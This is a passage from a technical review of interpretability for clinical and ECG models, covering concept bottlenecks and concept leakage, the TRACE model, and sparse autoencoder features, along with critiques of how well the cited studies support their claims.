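A designer can also decide before training what each part of a latent code should represent. Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data alone can't determine these meanings, so the designer has to add something, such as a fixed layout, labels for named concepts, or a rule about which part of the code each prediction may use.

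### Patient states on a map

Fortuin, Hüser and colleagues (2018), in *SOM-VAE*, placed patients on a two-dimensional grid, so that a stay becomes a path from cell to cell. An encoder turns the measurements at one time point into a code z. Every cell has a reference code of its own, and the model assigns the patient to the cell whose reference code e is closest to z. A decoder then rebuilds the measurements twice, once from z and once from e. Training minimises

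L = ‖x − x̂(e)‖² + ‖x − x̂(z)‖² + α‖z − e‖² + β Σₙ ‖n − z‖²

The formula starts with the errors of both reconstructions. The term with α keeps the patient's code close to the reference code of its cell. The term with β pulls the reference code n of each adjacent cell (above, below, left and right) towards z, so neighbouring cells come to represent similar patients.

The model also learns the probability of moving from each cell to every other. Two further terms favour high probabilities for moves that patients made and low ones for jumps across the map. A nurse could then see a patient drifting towards cells where many earlier patients died.

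The map avoids the rotation problem, because rotating all the codes and reference codes together leaves every patient in the same cell. But the cells have no clinical meaning assigned in advance, so someone still has to look at which patients land in each one. Retraining could also produce the same map flipped left to right.

Fortuin and colleagues tested the method on eICU records and on images of digits and clothing. Its successor, T-DPSOM, also tested on eICU, gives each patient a probability for every cell and uses a recurrent network to forecast the patient's path through the cells. Both methods are now mainly of historical interest.

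### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck model, every number in the code has a name, such as "kidney failure", and the model makes its final prediction from these numbers alone. Koh and colleagues built an early example that identified arthritis on X-rays by first predicting features such as a narrowed joint space.

The model has an encoder g, which turns the measurements x into concept numbers, and a final part f, which turns those numbers into a prediction. Training both together minimises

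Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) ]

The outer sum covers all patients. L_Y is the error in predicting the outcome y, and L_C is the error in predicting concept j, whose true value is cⱼ. λ sets how much weight the concept errors get. At λ = 0 the concept labels have no effect, and the result is an ordinary network.

A designer can instead train the encoder first and then fit f to its output, or train f separately on the true concept values. A "hard" model rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before the final step, while a "soft" model passes on the unrounded value.

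These codes appeal to hospitals because a doctor can correct the model. If it has wrongly predicted kidney failure, the doctor can set the number for kidney failure to 0 and get a new prediction. This only makes sense if that number represents kidney failure and nothing else.

### How a kidney number can carry the risk of death

Concept leakage is information in a concept's number beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose an invented soft model has kidney failure as its only concept, and eight patients get these numbers:

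| Patients | Kidney failure | Brain haemorrhage | Outcome | Kidney number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | No | Survived | 0.1 |
| 2 | Yes | No | Survived | 0.6 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Died | 0.9 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the kidney number identifies kidney failure correctly in all eight patients. With a cut-off of 0.75, it also predicts every death correctly, because the encoder uses the range between 0.5 and 1 to record the haemorrhage. A hard model would round 0.6 and 0.9 to the same value, so it could get at most six of the eight outcomes right.

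The leak makes corrections dangerous. If a doctor confirms kidney failure in one of the survivors by raising the value from 0.6 to 1, the prediction changes from survival to death, although the doctor has added no new information about the patient.

The training objective allows this. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the objective requires each number to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, one number's part of the code could contain the whole input.

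### Measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, c is the true concept, and ĉ is the model's number for it. In the example, knowing that a patient has kidney failure leaves one bit of uncertainty about the outcome, and knowing that a patient doesn't have it leaves none, for an average of 0.5 bits. The model's number for kidney failure removes all of this uncertainty, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

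Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use two scores. The concepts-task score measures how much more a number reveals about the outcome than the true concept does:

CTL = I(ĉ, y)/H(y) − I(c, y)/H(y)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing the kidney number removes all uncertainty about the outcome and knowing the true concept removes 38% of it, so the score is 0.62. A negative result counts as zero, because it indicates a badly learned concept. The interconcept score makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. It would rise if, for example, knowing the kidney number reduced uncertainty about liver failure more than knowing about kidney failure itself does.

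An older test replaces the model's concept numbers with the true values and checks whether accuracy drops. For the eight patients, accuracy would drop from 100% to 75%. Parisini and colleagues consider a drop proof of leakage, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule it out. Their concepts-task score correlated with how much such replacements hurt performance in all eight test settings, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. The settings used artificial data, bird photographs and skin lesions, and the correlation was weakest for the skin lesions, the only medical data.

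They also looked for causes of leakage. It rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed some of the concepts a task needed, and in 7 of 9 when they used a final step too simple for the task. Raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero. Missing concepts are the biggest worry for intensive care because no short list can cover everything that can kill a patient.

Preventing leakage can reduce accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues penalized any information in a number that its concept doesn't explain. For images of objects on a robot arm, the penalty removed all the leakage they measured, but accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. They had deliberately chosen concepts that omitted factors the task depended on, so most of the original accuracy came from leakage. For bird species, with a more useful set of concepts, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%, though some leakage remained.

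### Organ failure scores as concepts

Ragkousis and Parbhoo also tried concept bottlenecks on MIMIC-IV, to predict whether ICU patients would recover or die. (Their results tables are headed MIMIC-III.) The records have no concept labels, so the researchers calculated the six organ scores that make up SOFA and sorted each into three levels of severity, which gave 18 yes-or-no concepts.

Their method first fits a decision tree to the true concepts, then lets each end branch split further using the encoder's probabilities for the concepts that led to that branch. All the patients in a branch have the same true values for those concepts, so any improvement from such a split comes from leaked information. This keeps leakage out of the rest of the tree and shows which patients it affects.

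| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hard concepts, decision tree | 81.65% |
| Leakage allowed only in end branches | 82.05% |
| Soft concepts, decision tree | 83.05% |
| Soft concepts, trained jointly, small network | 83.74% |
| Unrestricted network | 92.74% |

The hard model is 11 percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted network, and leakage recovers at most about two of those points. The encoder got 98.67% of the concepts right, so concept errors explain little of the gap. More likely, the gap arises because 18 severity levels leave out much of what predicts death. SOFA doesn't include age or lactate, for example. Accuracy is also a crude measure here, since it depends on how many patients died and doesn't show how many of those deaths each model predicted.

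### Concepts from clinical notes

A wider set of concepts might close the gap. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*. Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe inflammation of the lungs that leaves the blood short of oxygen. Hospitals often fail to record the diagnosis, and the researchers wanted to find cases in old records, which meant their model could use data from the whole stay.

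The study covered 1,953 MIMIC-IV patients with several days of respiratory failure. A clinician reviewed their notes, radiology reports and heart ultrasound reports and judged that 1,030 had ARDS. The first model predicted 14 concepts from 21 measurements and diagnoses. Twelve of the concepts were organ failure scores and two described earlier lung disease. The model's accuracy was 0.69, the same as an ordinary network's and slightly below the 0.71 of boosted trees.

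Narain and colleagues then had a language model answer eight yes-or-no questions about each patient's notes, such as whether they suggested pneumonia or heart failure, and fed the answers directly into the final step as extra concepts. Accuracy rose to 0.79, and an ordinary network given the same answers also reached 0.79. So the bottleneck had almost no effect on accuracy here, and the gain came from the notes.

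Some of that gain may be circular, because the clinician had used the same kinds of notes to decide who had ARDS, and one of the eight questions was whether the text suggested ARDS. Circularity can't explain all of it, because the pneumonia question alone raised accuracy to 0.76, compared with 0.73 for the ARDS question alone. But when experts checked the positive answers to the pneumonia question, only 56% were correct. A concept can evidently improve the diagnosis without being reliable, and a doctor who saw "pneumonia" listed as a reason would often be misled.

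Narain and colleagues also conclude that the notes reduced leakage, but this is less convincing. Their main evidence is that the mutual information between the true and predicted diagnoses rose from 0.08 to 0.21, but this figure rises whenever predictions improve, with or without leakage. They also report both of Parisini and colleagues' scores for each of the 14 original concepts. Averaged over the concepts, the interconcept score fell from 0.015 to 0.010, while the concepts-task score rose from 0.012 to 0.020. Narain and colleagues treat the concepts-task score as unchanged, but without error margins it's hard to tell whether the rise is real. If it is, Parisini and colleagues' rule for comparing two models doesn't determine which one has less leakage.

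The results of correcting concepts are also weaker than they look. In the model without notes, replacing several concepts with their true values fixed 24 of 77 missed cases and 40 of 46 false alarms. Replacing them with the average over all patients fixed 26 of the missed cases and 40 of the false alarms. An average contains no information about the individual patient, so it shouldn't work as well as the true values. The test included only patients whom the model had misclassified, so any change large enough to flip the prediction counted as a correction. A fairer test would also count how many correct predictions the same changes made wrong.

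### A code divided by medical knowledge

A designer without concept labels can still control which part of the code each prediction uses. *TRACE* (Jia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for ten-second electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Its data come from general ECG collections, not intensive care.

An encoder first summarises the recording in 128 numbers, and a further layer turns these into a code of 32. Jia and colleagues divided the 32 numbers into three parts before training and gave each diagnosis its own head, a small network that reads only one part:

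| Part of the code | Numbers | Diagnoses that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfusion (blood supply to the heart muscle) | 16 | Heart attack, ST-T changes |
| Structure | 8 | Thickened heart muscle |
| Conduction (spread of the electrical signal) | 8 | Conduction disturbances |

ST-T changes are abnormalities in the part of the trace recorded while the heart muscle recovers after each beat. A fifth head, for normal recordings, takes all 32 numbers as input.

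Training combines the diagnostic errors with a reconstruction loss, a KL term like that of a variational autoencoder, and a penalty on correlation between the parts:

R = Σ ⟨Zᵢ, Zⱼ⟩², summed over pairs of different parts

The decoder rebuilds the ECG through two pathways. One is named for depolarisation, the electrical activation that makes the heart muscle contract, and the other for repolarisation, the electrical recovery that follows.

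Compared with other models, TRACE did well on two datasets and poorly on the third. The table gives the AUROC and then macro F1, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, averaged over the diagnoses:

| Model | PTB-XL | Georgia | CPSC2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.920, 0.726 | 0.873, 0.674 | 0.893, 0.645 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.909, 0.720 | 0.811, 0.579 | 0.868, 0.598 |
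| ECGFounder | 0.914, 0.712 | 0.864, 0.646 | 0.958, 0.775 |

ECGFounder is a foundation model trained on more than ten million recordings. Jia and colleagues kept it frozen and fitted only a simple classifier to its codes, so the comparison may understate what it can do. On CPSC2018, which has nine labels, seven of the nine other models had a higher AUROC than TRACE. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a lack of space, since three diagnoses had to share eight numbers in two of the parts.

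They also trained a version without the division or the penalty. On PTB-XL, its AUROC was 0.017 lower and its macro F1 was 0.113 lower. On Georgia, the differences were 0.028 and 0.169. The division therefore seems to help, but the large F1 differences call for some caution because the undivided model used a different batch size on PTB-XL and lower numerical precision on Georgia. Both versions also used a fixed cut-off of 0.5, which can lower F1 even when a model ranks patients well.

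### What the audit of TRACE found

Jia and colleagues tested the code by erasing parts of it, applying probes and changing the decoder. When they set the perfusion part to zero, the AUROC on PTB-XL fell from 0.930 to 0.5 for heart attack and from 0.938 to 0.5 for ST-T changes, but stayed at 0.916 for conduction disturbances. Erasing the conduction part lowered the AUROC for conduction disturbances but not for the other two.

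The wiring guarantees this result. A head whose whole input is zero gives every patient the same score, which is equivalent to guessing, and the output of a head that never receives the erased part can't change. The test would catch a programming mistake, but it would give the same result if the perfusion part contained nothing about blood supply. The head for normal recordings would have been more interesting to test, because it reads all three parts and could depend on them to different degrees, but Jia and colleagues left its input intact during every erasure.

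A linear probe recovered ST-T changes from the perfusion part with an AUROC of 0.953, as intended, but another probe recovered them from the conduction part with an AUROC of 0.8675. Patients who have both ST-T changes and conduction disturbances don't explain the second result, because the AUROC from the conduction part was still 0.82 among patients with conduction disturbances and 0.84 among those without them.

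So the conduction part contains a lot of information about ST-T changes, and its head can use it. Jia and colleagues argue that erasure separates what the code contains from what a head uses. Erasing a whole part can show whether a head uses that part, but not which information within the conduction part affected the conduction diagnosis. Erasing only the ST-T information from that part would be a better test of whether the diagnosis depends on it.

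The leak is unsurprising because all three parts come from the same 128 numbers, and the penalty only discourages correlation between the parts. The wiring controls where information goes after it reaches the 32 numbers, but not what information reaches them.

Jia and colleagues also tested whether it matters which part of the code is assigned to which diagnosis. They split the code into four blocks of eight numbers, gave one block to each of the four specific diagnoses, and retrained the model with the blocks assigned differently. Macro F1 differed by only 0.001 (p = 0.619). AUROC was 0.0026 higher on average with the original assignment. They report p = 0.001 for the AUROC difference, but that p-value is probably too low, because they compared each of three original runs with three permuted ones and the nine comparisons weren't independent.

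If the blocks are interchangeable before training, we would expect similar performance. A block becomes useful for conduction disturbances because the conduction head takes it as input, whatever the block is called. Jia and colleagues present the result as good news because the medically motivated routing doesn't reduce accuracy. That's fair, but it also means that the model's accuracy isn't evidence that the blocks are named correctly.

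The decoder's pathways also did not match their names. Removing the repolarisation pathway raised the energy of the ST-T section of the rebuilt ECG by 7.7% and that of the QRS complex, the spike produced by activation of the main chambers, by 7.3%. If the pathway represented only recovery, removing it should have mainly affected the ST-T section. Removing the depolarisation pathway changed both energies by less than 1%, well within the variation between training runs. Models with permuted assignments gave similar results.

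TRACE does guarantee which numbers each diagnosis uses. A diagnosis of a conduction disturbance, for example, always comes from the same eight numbers, so no attribution method is needed to identify them. A developer investigating a wrong diagnosis can ignore the other 24, although the fault may lie earlier, in the shared encoder. Jia and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this guarantee and warn that users might mistake it for validity. To show that a number represents poor blood supply, they suggest comparing recordings from the same patients before and after a procedure that restores blood flow.

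An intensive care model could use the same design, with one part of the code for each organ system. It would then predict kidney failure from the kidney part alone. But the head that predicts death would need every part as input, like the head for normal ECGs, so its connections would not show which organ had raised the risk.

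## Splitting a trained model's codes into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each of the first model's latent codes as a combination of a few of them. A person then names a feature by looking at the patients who activate it most strongly. A sparse autoencoder can work on a model that already exists, unlike a concept bottleneck, which a designer has to build in before training.

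### How the split works

A common version keeps a fixed number of features, k, for each code:

a = TopK(W z + b)

ẑ = D a + c

Here z is the latent code. The first line computes a score for each feature, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The results, a, are the feature activations. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, a list of numbers as long as the code. The second line multiplies each direction by its activation and adds the results to rebuild the code. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to reduce the squared error ‖z − ẑ‖². The original model stays frozen, and training needs no clinical labels.

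Suppose a patient's code is (1, 2), the dictionary has three features, and k is 2. In this toy version, the encoder scores each feature by multiplying the code by the feature's direction:

| Feature | Direction | Score | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | (0.8, 0.6) | 2 | 2 |
| Kidney failure | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Sedation | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.4 | 0 |

The decoder computes 2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2), which is the original code. The split separates shock from kidney failure, which are mixed together in both numbers of the code. The dictionary can have more features than the code has numbers because only a few features are active at once. With k = 1, only the shock feature would remain.

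Rotating the code makes its individual numbers hard to interpret, but the features' activations need not change, because the directions can rotate with it. Training can still produce different directions. Suppose the data contain only shock and kidney failure, and kidney failure never occurs without shock at least as severe. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would then also rebuild every code perfectly, with activations of 1 and 2 for this patient. Neither feature would stand for shock alone, and a limit of two active features would still allow them.

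### From single events to broad features

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, applied the method to FlatASCEND, a transformer that predicts a patient's next medical event and when it will happen. An event might be a drug, a diagnosis or a troponin result in the top fifth of values. After each event, the model produces a code of 384 numbers. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of ten depths in the model, each with 3,072 features and k = 16.

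They measured how broad the features were on INSPECT, a set of outpatient records:

| Measure | First layer | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that respond to a single kind of event | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Kinds of event per feature, on average | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features confined to one category, such as drugs | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Share of the code's variance rebuilt | 100% | 84.8% |

Sainsbury and colleagues describe this as a progression from event detectors to clinical concepts. The detectors in the first layer are unsurprising, because the codes there probably represent little more than the latest event. The vocabulary has only 220 kinds of event, so 3,072 features are more than enough for each kind to have its own.

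The broad features in layer 6 are harder to classify as concepts or just mixtures. One feature from the MIMIC-IV version responded to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors often combine to sedate ventilated patients. That looks like a real concept, though it describes treatment rather than illness. Another feature, the best single predictor of death, responded most to high troponin, but also to high white cell counts and electrolyte replacement. High troponin made up only 30% of its activations, so calling it "high troponin" would leave out most of what it responds to.

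### What the split loses

To test how much information survives, Sainsbury and colleagues predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of each record. They averaged the sparse features over all events, fitted a logistic regression and did the same with the original codes. As a baseline, they simply counted how often each kind of event occurred. The AUROCs were:

| Data | Sparse features | Original code | Event counts |
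|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| eICU | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |

On MIMIC-IV, the sparse features did worse than event counts at predicting death, so an explanation based on them would miss something that matters for the prediction. On eICU, the loss in performance was small and within the margin of error. The eICU result is probably the better guide to intensive care. The MIMIC-IV data covered 425,000 admissions, more than four times the number of ICU stays in that database, so most of those admissions did not involve intensive care.

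With the whole stay as input, the sparse features scored higher on MIMIC-IV, at 0.997 versus 0.975. Sainsbury and colleagues discount this result because events late in a stay, such as orders for comfort care, reveal the outcome. The codes may also have included the outcome itself, since they left the event that records a death out of the counts but do not describe doing the same for the codes.

The sparse features were much worse than the original code at predicting how long outpatients' stays would last, explaining 13% of the variance compared with 67%. With k = 128 instead of 16, the figure fell below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than using the average stay for everyone. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that sparse features suit discrete events better than continuous quantities. That may be true, but a larger k should preserve more of the code, so the negative result looks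 more like overfitting in the regression.

### Features that change with the seed

A feature's name is only useful after retraining if the feature reappears. Sainsbury and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoder on the outpatient data with three random seeds and paired the most similar features. They counted a pair as a match if the cosine between the two directions was above 0.7. (A cosine of 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.) Only 21% of features recurred in layer 6. The figure was 42% in the first layer, presumably because a detector for one kind of event is easy to find again.

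The problem also occurs outside medicine. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that 30% of features recurred across random seeds in one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because studies count matches differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes a stricter count in which a feature's encoder and decoder directions must both match, while Sainsbury and colleagues compared only the decoder directions. Both counts use a cosine threshold of 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees between matched directions.

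*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) trains sparse autoencoders on six pretrained electrocardiogram (ECG) models, at five depths in each model, with five dictionary sizes and three seeds, for a total of 450 settings. Every code has 768 numbers, and the dictionaries range from 768 to 24,576 features. The limit on active features applies to a whole batch of ECGs, so a complicated ECG can use more than the average of 96.

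Duan ran all 450 settings on a public ECG collection and again on 100,000 ECGs from MIMIC-IV patients. For each pair of seeds, Duan compared up to 256 of the most active features from each run. On the MIMIC-IV ECGs, the matched features had an average cosine of only 0.29 to 0.38, depending on the model. But the subspaces that the features spanned, meaning all the codes that combinations of them could produce, had an overlap of 0.70 to 0.78, where 1 means identical. This is far above the overlap of about 0.33 that two random sets of 256 directions in a code of 768 numbers would have by the usual measure.

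The toy code shows how both results can be true. One run finds the directions for shock and kidney failure, and another finds (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both pairs span the same plane, so the subspaces overlap completely, but the features differ.

A name like "fast heart rate" therefore belongs to one feature from one training run. After retraining, the code probably still contains the information about heart rate, but different features may share it, and a hospital would have to name the features again. Duan suggests treating the subspace as the more stable unit. That seems right for comparing models, but 256 directions span a third of the code, which is far too much for one name. Finding a small subspace for a single property would be more useful, and a probe already does something close to this when the property is known in advance.

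Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. Many features were stable, appearing in nearly every run, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. If clinical models behave the same way, a hospital could train several sparse autoencoders and name only the features that recur.

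More data may also help. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared small training runs on language models with a run on 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. In one model, the share of features that matched the large run under a strict count rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the large run's, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the features will recur. Hospital datasets are small by these standards (INSPECT has 19,000 patients), which may partly explain the 21%.

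### Are sparse features easier to read?

Duan also checked how well single features track 49 ECG measurements, such as heart rate and QRS duration. For each measurement, Duan picked the feature that correlated with it most strongly in the training data, measured that correlation in new patients, and repeated this with the individual numbers of the original code.

In all six models, the original numbers in the code had higher correlations than the sparse features. For the ECG-JEPA model, the average correlation was 0.42 for the best number and 0.34 for the best sparse feature, although there were 6,144 features to choose from and only 768 numbers. The sparse features still had higher correlations than random directions, which reached 0.29.

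This is some evidence against the idea that splitting a code makes it easier to read, but correlation can understate how readable a sparse feature is. A feature that responds only to very fast heart rates would correlate weakly with heart rate across all patients, even though it would be easy to name and useful to a doctor.

### Features with time windows

A feature in an ordinary sparse autoencoder is just a direction, so it doesn't specify which measurements it concerns or when. Yeo and colleagues designed the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder to include both. It works on ICU models that produce a code for each measurement, and it arranges these codes on a grid of 48 hours by up to 135 variables. There are 1,280 features. Each one rebuilds the codes of at most three variables, within up to four time windows, which Yeo and colleagues call islands. A window is a bell curve:

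g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

The network sets the centre μ and the width σ separately for each patient. With a centre at hour 24 and a width of 3 hours, the feature has full weight at hour 24, 61% at hour 27 and 1% at hour 33. One feature might cover creatinine and urea, two blood markers of kidney function, from about hour 18 to hour 30.

In stage A, the first of two training stages, the autoencoder learns its dictionary by reconstructing the frozen model's codes from 128 windows per patient, without using the predictions. Penalties keep a feature's windows apart and push it to take its variables from one organ system. In the finished dictionary, 91.9% of features have at least two variables from the same system, compared with 36.9% without the organ penalty. Much of the features' organ specificity therefore comes from the penalty, so it is weak evidence that the original model organises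 its codes by organ.

In stage B, the dictionary is frozen too, and a small network called the selector learns which windows matter for each prediction. It minimises

L = (s_keep − s_model)² + 0.1 × max(0, 0.5 − d(s_full − s_drop))

Each s is a prediction in log-odds. The original model gives s_model, the selected windows alone give s_keep, a larger pool of windows gives s_full, and the windows left out of the selection give s_drop. The sign d is +1 if the model predicts the outcome and −1 if it doesn't. The loss is low when the selected windows alone reproduce the model's prediction and removing them clearly weakens it.

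Yeo and colleagues compared the method with attribution methods on five ICU models, using the average change in prediction after removing the top-scored measurements (AOPC). Each cell gives the new method's result and then the best result among the other methods:

| Model | Nearest value | Deleted | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned | 0.086, 0.063 | 0.197, 0.191 | 0.092, 0.100 |
| Binned, pretrained | 0.076, 0.054 | 0.071, 0.069 | 0.071, 0.086 |
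| HyMaTE | 0.097, 0.062 | 0.118, 0.143 | 0.099, 0.098 |
| BAT | 0.043, 0.037 | 0.074, 0.100 | 0.038, 0.071 |
| STraTS | 0.016, 0.071 | 0.067, 0.252 | 0.015, 0.106 |

The main result, that the method was the most faithful on four of the five models, holds only when the test replaces each removed measurement with the patient's nearest other value. The method leads on two models when the test deletes measurements and on one when it replaces them with medians. Those three leads are small enough to be due to chance.

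The results on STraTS were poor, probably because the model repeatedly averages each measurement's code with information from the others, which blurs the differences between measurements. When Yeo and colleagues changed this step, the AOPC for predicting death rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the 0.048 of integrated gradients.

Stage B trains the selector on something very similar to the faithfulness test, so part of its success is expected. The dictionary also contributes, since on one task a selector trained directly on the original codes reached only 0.038, compared with 0.149 for the full method. But an ordinary sparse autoencoder with an adapted selector reached 0.155, so the time windows and variable sets aren't what makes the method faithful. Yeo and colleagues accept this and argue that their purpose is to make the features readable.

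### The same variables, different patients

Yeo and colleagues retrained both stages with three seeds and matched the features:

| Measure | Matched features | Random matches |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between variable weights | 0.724 | 0.034 |
| At least two of three main variables shared | 77% | 1.2% |
| Similarity of timing within patients | 0.724 | 0.382 |
| Correlation of activation across patients | 0.408 | 0.093 |

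They call the structure strongly reproducible, but their 77% isn't directly comparable with FlatASCEND's 21%. The cosine here compares which variables a feature uses, while the FlatASCEND cosine compares directions in the code. Two features can use the same variables and mean opposite things. For example, the dictionary's "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" and "Stable Acid–Base Balance" features both rely mainly on total carbon dioxide and base excess, but patients with the first had much higher odds of dying and patients with the second had much lower odds.

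The matching also uses timing, which should prevent some of these mistakes. Still, the correlation across patients matters most to anyone who wants to reuse a feature's name, and it is modest, at 0.41. A feature called "acute kidney injury" in one run could match one in the next run that responds to a rather different group of patients.

Keeping the dictionary fixed avoids much of this. When Yeo and colleagues retrained only the selector, its feature rankings correlated at 0.87 between seeds. When they applied a dictionary from MIMIC-III to later MIMIC-IV patients without retraining, the AOPC fell only from 0.149 to 0.130, but both datasets come from the same hospital.

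Holland and colleagues used a dictionary of sparse features in their work on abdominal CT scans, reports and laboratory results. They found 4,463 associations between these features and later diseases at one site, and 74% of them replicated at another institution with the same dictionary. They wanted to find new disease markers rather than audit a model. Such associations can be tested whatever the features are called, so misnaming a feature matters less.

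### Who names a feature

The Temporal Island study used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to name the features. For each feature, the model received the three main variables, the odds ratio for death, and records from patients who activated the feature strongly. Four clinicians with at least ten years' experience then rated 30 of the names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40.

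So most of the names were reasonable descriptions of the records shown. But the clinicians agreed only weakly on individual names, with kappas of 0.11 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. A common objection was that a name gave a specific cause, such as cardiogenic shock (shock caused by heart failure), when the variables couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

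The clinicians saw the same information as the language model, including the same patients with high activation. A name can fit those patients but not others. In a better test, a clinician would predict from the name alone which new patients have high activation and which have low.

Language models can also find a plausible name for almost any feature. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained on random, untrained language models still received plausible descriptions. Yeo and colleagues had a similar problem labelling the features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder. For one patient, the top features included ones named "stable vital signs" and "hypotension requiring vasopressors". These features were active in every patient, so the names seem to have described whichever patients ranked highest for each feature.

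*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) tested feature names more strictly, on CT and MRI images. One run of a medical language model described a feature from the images that activated it most strongly, and a separate run was used to pick that description out of five. The pick was right for 70 of 100 features with one imaging model and 83 of 100 with another, where guessing would give 20. This is good evidence that the descriptions were specific, but the 100 features were the most coherent ones, both runs used the same images, and no radiologist checked the answers.

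Wesp and colleagues also included an imaging model with random weights as a control. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt up to 91.5% of the variance in its codes, about as much as for a trained model, but its features were far worse at identifying anatomy. Any hospital could easily run the same control. If an untrained model's features get equally convincing names, the names are little evidence of what the trained model has learned.

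### What the names add to an explanation

Yeo and colleagues also tested whether their features lead to better written explanations. Claude wrote two short explanations of each predicted risk of death, both with access to the patient's full record. One was based on the top five features with their names and descriptions, and the other on the 75 measurements that integrated gradients scored highest. The four clinicians compared the explanations for 50 patients:

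| Question | Features preferred | Integrated gradients preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do? | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Which better reflects its source analysis? | 4 | 4 | 42 |

These are majority votes, and the clinicians rarely agreed beyond chance on individual patients. The last question was whether the text matches the list of features or measurements it is based on, so it doesn't test whether either explanation is faithful to the model.

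GPT-4o judged the same 50 pairs and also preferred the features on clinical concepts, by 33 to 15. When Yeo and colleagues removed the names and descriptions but kept the variables, time windows and weights, the lead shrank to 24 to 23. In another test, the language model first summarised the measurements from integrated gradients as concepts for each patient. Explanations based on those summaries beat those based on named features by 39 to 11.

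Most of the advantage therefore came from the words a language model had added. Yeo and colleagues point out that the names summarise evidence from many patients, which a list of scores for one patient can't provide. When they restored a summary of that evidence without the names, the features led again, by 31 to 19, though the benefit was smaller than with the names. The clinicians didn't repeat their comparison without the names, so these results come from GPT-4o alone.

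### Changing a feature and watching the model

A feature's name lets us predict what will happen when someone changes the feature. For example, switching off a feature named "acute kidney injury" should lower the predicted risk for a patient whose kidneys are failing.

When Yeo and colleagues switched off the 26 most important of the 64 features selected for each patient, the predicted risk of death changed by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 10 points when they switched off 26 chosen at random. This shows that the model's predictions depend on these features and that the ranking is informative, but it doesn't test whether the features are named correctly.

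Sainsbury and colleagues tested whether certain features represent a high INR, a laboratory value that rises when blood clots more slowly. The drug warfarin slows clotting and so raises the INR, and the INR also tends to rise in the future events that FlatASCEND generates for patients on warfarin. If the features represent a high INR, weakening them should make this generated rise smaller.

The obvious way to switch off a feature is to replace the code with a reconstruction that leaves it out, but this also brings in all the reconstruction error. Sainsbury and colleagues therefore subtracted only the feature's own contribution from the original code. In the toy example, switching off kidney failure this way turns (1, 2) into (1.6, 1.2). The method reduced the noise about 86-fold. The table shows how much the warfarin effect changed, and a negative number means that it became weaker, as expected:

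| Intervention | INR features | Random features, average |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, code replaced by reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 |
| Layer 6, contribution subtracted | −0.010 | +0.037 |
| Layer 9, contribution subtracted | −0.039 | −0.022 |
| Layer 9, stronger reduction | −0.140 | −0.055 |

Sainsbury and colleagues report larger effects for the INR features than for random features in three of the four experiments, but in one of those three the warfarin effect became stronger instead of weaker (+0.034). All four results were within the range that random sets of features produced, so the experiments don't show that the INR features do what their name suggests. The −0.140 is also less impressive than it looks, because the group had previously measured the whole warfarin effect at 0.052. If the effect started near that level here, changing random features was enough to wipe it out.

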